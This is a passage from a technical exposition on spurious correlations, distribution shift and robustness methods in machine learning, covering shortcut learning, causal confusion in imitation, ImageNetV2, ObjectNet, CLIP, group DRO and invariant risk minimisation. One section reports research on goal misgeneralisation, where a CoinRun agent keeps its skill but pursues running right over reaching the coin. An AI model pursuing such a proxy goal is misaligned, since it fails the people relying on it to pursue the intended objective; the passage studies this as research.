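Nagarajan and colleagues call the first reason a geometric skew. It concerns the max-margin classifier, which gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction while keeping its weights as small as possible. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on separable data. In the image data the researchers examined, fitting more examples required larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more hard-to-classify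 cases.

Take photographs of cows and camels in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape has to fit every photograph, which requires weights of size $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. If the background takes care of the typical photographs, shape has to fit only the exceptions, which requires a much smaller $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$. Using the background therefore keeps the weights smaller. With $\rho=\lVert w_{\min}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a background coded as $\pm1$, the weight on the background satisfies

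$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\; w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac1\rho-1$$

If $\rho=0.04$, this weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so a cow that scored exactly 1 drops below zero and the model classifies it as a camel. As exceptions become more common in the training data, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the upper limit approaches zero.

The other reason, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose that the relevant feature equals the label exactly, and a cue with values $\pm1$ agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples. If $a$ is the weight on the relevant feature and $b$ the weight on the cue, the average exponential loss is

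$$L=p\,e^{-(a+b)}+(1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

The max-margin classifier for these data ignores the cue. But gradient descent from zero raises $b$ until the two terms balance, at $b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. By then the model classifies everything correctly, the loss is small, and $a$ grows only like the logarithm of the training time $t$. The cue's relative weight therefore shrinks very slowly:

$$\frac{b}{a}\approx\frac{\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

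With $p=0.9$, the ratio takes about 100,000 units of training time to fall to 0.1 and about 6 billion to reach 0.05. At a ratio of 0.1, a cue has to be more than ten times its usual strength to overturn the answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect separately in neural networks. They made a balanced image dataset and duplicated the examples in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating examples doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the cue.

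A model may also rely on a cue that nobody would notice. In another of their experiments, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, and the tint was not correlated with the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test picture was greenish. They traced the fall to a correlation between the label and a subtle difference between colour channels.

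### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The *k*-cue example has one best set of weights, so any learner with enough data ends up with the same weakness. But often many models fit the training distribution about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call such training underspecified and illustrate it with the early weeks of an epidemic.

Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.1 a day both when $\beta=0.2$ and $D=10$ and when $\beta=1.1$ and $D=1$. Under the standard epidemic model, infections peak at 15% of the population for the ten-day illness and at 0.4% for the one-day illness. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast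 depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test set, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated images, so choosing the copy with the highest ordinary score would not have helped.

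Copies of a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Scale raised accuracy a great deal, but the copies still differed on low-contrast images, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the differences in these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged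 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

Fixing the two kinds of failure affects test accuracy differently. With 16 cues, a classifier that ignores them loses six points of test accuracy. When training is underspecified, a model that avoids the shortcut may score just as well on the ordinary test as one that uses it, but developers can't identify it from that test.

### When more information makes a policy worse

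The actions of a robot or a car also affect the cues it sees next. In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers hold the brake for a while, so in most recorded frames the light predicts braking very well. A policy that brakes when the light is on fits the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the policy has braked. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake from cues on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

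A driving policy trained to imitate an expert can easily learn to repeat the previous action, because the expert's actions rarely change from one moment to the next. If the correct action changes in one video frame out of fifty, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert in 98% of frames but is wrong every time the action changes. Testing the policy on more recordings of the expert doesn't expose this problem, because the previous action in each frame is still the expert's and not the policy's own.

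De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in a car-on-a-hill task, a simulated hopping robot and several Atari games. They added the previous action to the policy's observations; in the games, they showed it as a symbol on the screen. Policies given this information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the policy given the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

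They also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained with simulated driving in the video game GTA V. One policy saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6, and the comparison does not isolate the cause. But causal confusion would produce this combination of better prediction and worse driving. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination as typical of causally confused agents.

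*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan's group added the misleading cue to simplified environments by hand. The paper studies the more common case in which a policy sees a history of observations and can recover the previous action from them. Removing all history is generally a poor solution, because a driver needs it to judge things like another car's speed.

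An experiment can separate a cause from a mere correlate. Switching the brake light on and off, for example, would show that it doesn't change the driver's behaviour. De Haan and colleagues apply this idea by training a single policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward.

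### Skill that carries over to the wrong goal

A policy that waits for a brake light drives badly, but an agent can also keep its skill in a new setting and apply it to the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to obtain a reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually running past the coin.

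The reward was correct, but going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level. To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The system's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the agent's actions.

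The agent may not have ignored the coin entirely. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would if it couldn't see the coin and only ran into it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent's reward in the new setting is low and its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of arbitrary ones. Using this comparison in a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

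The agent pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and its agent found coins anywhere. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

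Further training in the new setting may also help. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent learned to generalise correctly after it continued training, without reward, on the changed levels.

### Whether large pretrained models still use shortcuts

Most of these experiments used small networks or narrow training data. Large pretrained models learn from much broader data, which should contain more examples where a shortcut fails. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this reduces reliance on shortcuts but does not eliminate it.

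*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images. Its 1,364 questions cover 124 types of misleading correlation, and the best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. The low scores mean that many models share these weaknesses. They don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the collection started from real questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the gain appeared to extend to situations that the training examples did not cover.

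*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) varies incidental features of the documents that a language model receives along with a question. Larger Qwen2.5 models were generally more robust across a range of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but even the largest remained sensitive. Models of every size were robust to one of the five kinds of feature. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, so neither study establishes how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

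A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model avoids incidental cues, because the benchmark may contain shortcuts of its own. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes statistical shortcuts, such as two objects that often appear together, from semantic ones, where a model can answer a question from its wording without the image. *GridVQA-X* (2026) lists earlier findings that models do this. *MVI-Bench* (2025) includes only a few cases of spurious correlation among its misleading images, but warns that even a small proportion of such cases in a training set of millions or billions of pairs could produce a systematic bias.

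If engineers know which cue is misleading, they can sometimes correct for it without retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input with the cue changed, then take a weighted average of the original model's predictions. For the table rule, this would mean showing the classifier the same object on both tables. The method performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced. Matton and colleagues also prove that the best weights depend on the training distribution, so in general the trained model and unlabelled test data are not enough to calculate them.

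## What changed test sets and new hospitals reveal

In 2019, two groups tested existing image classifiers on new photographs without retraining the classifiers. One group tried to keep everything else about the test the same, while the other deliberately changed the room, the camera angle and each object's orientation. Accuracy fell in both tests, though for partly different reasons.

### Repeating the ImageNet test

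Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of many of the originals, and kept to a similar upload period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates for a class such as "goldfish" and selected those that showed it. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues sampled ten photographs per class to match the selection frequencies of the original test photographs, producing a set of 10,000 called ImageNetV2.

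Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a classifier's error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error on the distributions behind them. The rise in error has three parts:

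$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_D-L_S)+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_{S'}-L_{D'})$$

The last part is sampling error, which is about one point for 10,000 photographs and so can't explain the drop. The first part arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test photographs over the years. Newer models have had more of this tuning, so they should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The results closely fit the line

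$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

in percentage points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have cost every model the same amount, but they consider the middle part, a difference between the distributions, the leading explanation.

They also used different selection rules to build two other test sets from the same pool. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

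| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand. The choice of rule alone changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they compared.

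### Whether the new photographs were harder

By these figures, the photographs in ImageNetV2 were no harder than the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the comparison. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If somebody flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and match the rigged coins, even though it is still fair.

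ImageNet's makers had already filtered out unclear photographs, but the new candidates still included many. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be luck for a new candidate than for an original. In a simple model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the unfiltered pool's distribution of true frequencies. When $n$ workers are used for matching, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set has ImageNet's distribution and the rest has the pool's. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set has the pool's distribution.

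Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge again whether each photograph matched its label. On average, 85.2% of workers said it did for ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2 photographs. After the researchers corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in model accuracy between the two test sets remained unexplained. By this estimate, about 70% of the drop came from photographs that people found less clear.

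This only partly explains the classifiers' lower accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people labelled both sets about equally accurately. A careful person can still correctly label a photograph that some workers pass over in a grid of 48.

### Changing the room, the angle and the pose

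In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed three incidental variables, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to change none. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 object rotations to use, and showed the pose with an animated box. It almost never showed a picture of the object, because that could have steered workers towards typical examples. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs taken by 5,982 workers, covering 313 kinds of object, including mugs. The three variables allow 600 combinations for each kind of object, but the set has only about 160 photographs of each kind.

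Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, trained on ImageNet, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers and drills but under 5% of the plates.

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. Barbu and colleagues report that keeping only the better-performing conditions mostly restored the accuracy seen on ImageNet. This probably overstates the effect, because they ranked the conditions separately for each class after seeing the results. With about three photographs per class for each rotation, some rotations would score well by chance.

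In a second, more convincing test, the researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Eight photographs per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it only to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. A few examples should have been enough to correct a uniform difference, such as the look of phone pictures, but eight photographs cannot cover 600 combinations. Retraining the whole network might have helped more than retraining one layer.

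Critics questioned whether the three variables caused the drop in accuracy. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that Barbu's group gave whole scenes containing several objects to models designed to recognise one. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) suggests that the drop could result from training on individual objects. In that case ObjectNet would show a problem with distractors more than with unfamiliar angles. But Barbu and colleagues say that its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, often against fairly plain backgrounds. Accuracy also fell by 40 to 45 points when a classifier could give five answers, which should leave room to name both the intended object and another one behind it.

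In a preliminary test, seven people correctly named the objects in a scene about 95% of the time. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023) describes a later experiment that measured difficulty for people more carefully. Participants saw photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then chose the object from 50 options. The time people need to recognise a photograph measures its difficulty without depending on any classifier. After more than 200,000 trials, the researchers found that ImageNet and ObjectNet both consisted mostly of photographs that people recognise quickly. The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet is therefore hard to blame on photographs that are difficult for everyone. Larger models had improved considerably on the easy photographs but less on the difficult ones.

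### Accuracy on the line

If a new classifier does better on ImageNetV2 than an old one, it may only be a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects by asking how accurate a model is on the shifted set compared with ordinary models that have the same standard accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

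Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the prediction from a line through the ordinary models. Using the line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, two imaginary models compare as follows:

| Model | Standard set | Shifted set | Prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 69% | 63% | +6 points |
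| B | 85% | 74% | 74% | 0 |

Model B is more accurate on both sets, but only model A loses less accuracy than expected. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models this way, including 86 that used some technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning new photographs rather than digitally altered ones. Robustness to artificial noise or blur was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

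Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Yet among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. The models did better than expected for their standard accuracy mainly because that accuracy had fallen so far.

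In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models. For ImageNetV2, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between models, after a rescaling described below. On CIFAR-10 and its variants, nearest-neighbour methods, which predate deep learning, fell on the same lines as modern networks. More training data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it.

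Some of the data came from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real applications. In its iWildCam dataset, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the wild. The test photographs come from cameras not used for training, so the angle, lighting and background all differ. On iWildCam, a line explained 88% of the variation between pretrained models but only 54% between models trained from scratch. A line explained 98% of the variation on another WILDS dataset, which tests models on satellite images taken at least three years after the training images.

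Domain adaptation theory does not predict such lines. The bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues only limits how far accuracy can fall, whereas the accuracy of these models fell by a consistent and predictable amount.

Recht and colleagues offer one possible explanation, based only on difficulty. Suppose model $j$ has skill $s_j$ and correctly labels a photograph of difficulty $\tau$ with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. If difficulty has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over the photographs gives

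$$\text{accuracy}_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives a quantity that rises linearly with skill. This holds for any test set, so accuracies rescaled this way form a straight line when those on one set are plotted against those on another. If both sets have $\sigma=1$ and the second is harder by 0.5 on average, a model with 75% accuracy on the first gets 62.6% on the second, and a model with 90% gets 82.3%. The first drop is about the size of the real one on ImageNetV2.

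Miller and colleagues obtain a line from a shift instead. In their model, the inputs for each of two labels form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with high probability,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

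The error in this approximation shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights and so barely affects its score. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%.

Since harder examples and a shift can both produce a line, finding one does not reveal which of them caused the drop.

### Why CLIP left the line

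In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP did much better on changed test sets than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the closest match from a set of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a mug", so it can sort pictures into the ImageNet classes without training on ImageNet. Researchers call this zero-shot use. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural distribution shifts by up to 75%. They had expected an improvement, because a model that has not trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only there.

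CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five of them in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. One was the contrastive loss, a training objective that teaches the model to match pictures with their captions.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Earlier studies trained models on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
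| Captions during training | Train on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures with captions or with class labels | Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line |
| Descriptions during use | Try over a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model | No better than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Train on ImageNet with several contrastive methods | Little or no effective robustness |
| Source of the pictures | Train on a different collection, with hardly any use of text | About as robust as CLIP trained on that collection |

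For the last test, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned photographs. They trained one model on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions mattered only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied collection without labelling it by hand.

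Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP owes its robustness to more diverse training data. Their experiments give strong evidence that the choice of pictures matters, but they compare whole collections, which differ in more than diversity. Both YFCC and ImageNet draw heavily on Flickr, so the source website does not explain the difference in robustness. One plausible difference is that ImageNet's workers removed pictures in which the object was hard to make out.

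More data from elsewhere does not always help. In the study by Taori and colleagues, a network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite images. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera on a tree but matters less for pictures all taken from overhead.

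CLIP's advantage also has limits. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces CLIP's robustness, although a significant part remains. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that the gains are largely confined to natural shifts, and that CLIP generally does no better than standard models on the other kinds of shift in the benchmark.

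The performance of 2025 and 2026 models on shifted data is harder to judge, and the 2019 drops are not reliable estimates for them. Many now answer questions about images instead of choosing from 1,000 classes, and a model trained on much of the web may already have seen pictures like those in a "shifted" test. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still warns that models with strong in-distribution results may degrade sharply on medical images, charts, screenshots or pictures with unusual lighting, and that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of questions systematically. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) presents its audit as the first holistic evaluation of these models on natural but difficult variations across classification, segmentation and question answering.

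### Where the line breaks

Each incidental cue added to the mug classifiers raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it once the cues became uninformative, so the two accuracies do not follow a rising line. In Miller's theory, the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to the classifier, but here the shift affects exactly the cues the classifier relies on.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on data from a new setting. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

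Miller and colleagues also found cases with no clear line. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line explained only 44% of the variation between models. The figure rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images.

The most serious case was Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, which contains images of small patches of breast tissue from several hospitals' microscope slides. A model has to detect whether a patch contains tumour tissue, and the shifted test uses slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes how a patch looks but not whether it contains a tumour.

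Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation was still large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the variation significantly but did not remove it.

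These results distinguish distribution shift from harder examples more clearly than ImageNetV2 does. Some models were as accurate at the new hospital as at the old ones, so the new hospital's slides can't be much harder. The models that failed had probably learned something about the training hospitals' slides that was not true of the new hospital's.

Part of the variation may come from the test set. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so thousands of them can amount to far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images and found that repetition in the test set increased the variation much more than repetition in the training set.

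A hospital considering such a model therefore learns little from a score of 95% elsewhere, but it could detect a bad failure with a fairly small test on its own slides. With 100 independent patches, half of them containing tumour tissue, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for a model that is guessing and smaller for an accurate one. A test of this size can distinguish 50% accuracy from 95%, provided the patches come from many different patients.

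## Training methods meant to survive a changed distribution

A hospital can find out with little effort that a model fails on its slides, but it then needs a model that works on them. The proposed remedies change the training objective, alter the training examples, retrain part of the model or let it adapt during use. They all depend on some extra information or assumption, and they tend to fail when the information is unavailable or the assumption is false.

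### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst, instead of its average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

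Bird type and background together define four groups. If $\hat P_g$ is the training data in group $g$, the method looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\left[L(y,f_\theta(x))\right]$$

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model that does well on its worst group will therefore do well however common each group becomes.

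The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. When it draws an example from group $g$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step, scaled by $q_g$. Groups with high losses gain weight and so have more influence on the model. The extra work adds less than 5% to training time.

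With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but had no effect on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. The networks had fitted every training group almost perfectly, so even the worst group's training loss was already close to zero. Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data so closely. A heavy penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% with group DRO, but lowered it to 21.3% with ordinary training, which fitted the common groups and let accuracy fall on the rare one.

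Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately and added, for comparison, a simpler method that samples every group equally often. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
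| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the two image sets, most of the gain came from equal sampling, which is easier to implement. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Someone has to know which cue is misleading and label it in every training example, although the model doesn't need these labels once it is in use. The number of groups also grows quickly with each added cue. Two possible answers and eight two-valued cues make 512 groups, which would leave an average of about nine Waterbirds pictures in each. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the groups can still help when they are somewhat wrong. But the guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so it doesn't extend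 to a hospital that uses a new stain.

### Making the settings indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove whatever distinguishes one setting from another. The network has three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor, and a domain classifier that uses the features to guess where an input came from. With parameters $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$, and losses $L_y$ for the labels and $L_d$ for the domains, the objective is

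$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-c\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

In domain-adversarial training, a domain classifier learns to tell the settings apart while the feature extractor learns features that make this difficult. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains both together using a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number, $-c$, on the backward pass. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as features that are the same across domains but still predict the label.

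In the bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, this reduces the divergence between the two settings, measured on the features instead of the raw pictures. In its basic form, the method needs labelled examples from the laboratory and unlabelled ones from the kitchen. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) used it as a baseline in *Tent*. It cut the error from 40.8% to 18.3% on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only from 18.2% to 15.0% for a classifier that learned digits from photographs of house numbers and was tested on handwritten ones.

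Matching the features can do harm if the correct answers occur in different proportions across settings. Suppose half of the objects in the laboratory are mugs, but only a fifth of those in the kitchen. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, the classifier must label the same share of objects as mugs in both. Its two error rates then add up to at least 30%, so a classifier that made no errors in the laboratory would be wrong about at least 30% of the objects in the kitchen.

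### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) allows the features to differ between settings, but requires the same rule for using them to be the best one everywhere. Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be the classifier that uses them, and let $R^e$ be the risk in environment $e$. With $E$ training environments, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

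In the worked example with incidental cues, the best weight for a cue is 0.5 in a home where it averages $0.5y$ and 0.2 in a home where it averages $0.2y$. No single weight is best in both homes, so the constraint excludes the cue. The shape measurement keeps its weight because it behaves the same way in every home.

This constrained problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient. In a slightly more general form, it is

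$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\gamma\left\lVert\nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The gradient is zero when no small change to $w$ would help in that environment. The published algorithm fixes $w$ at 1 and trains only $\Phi$.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the original objective succeeds. They assume that each input mixes invariant features with $d_e$ environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They also assume unlimited data from each environment. If the mixing is linear, then under mild conditions the best solution ignores the environmental features if and only if

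$$E>d_e$$

An example with two cues and two homes shows why. In home A, the table cue averages $0.5y$ and the lighting cue $0.2y$; in home B, the table averages $0.2y$ and the lighting $0.5y$. Neither cue passes the test by itself, but their sum averages $0.7y$ in both homes. The best weight on the sum is 0.35 in both, so the sum satisfies the constraint. Adding it to the shape measurement raises accuracy from 93.3% to 94.3% in both homes, so the method selects it. In a new home where the cues average $-0.2y$ and $-0.5y$, accuracy falls to 89.8%.

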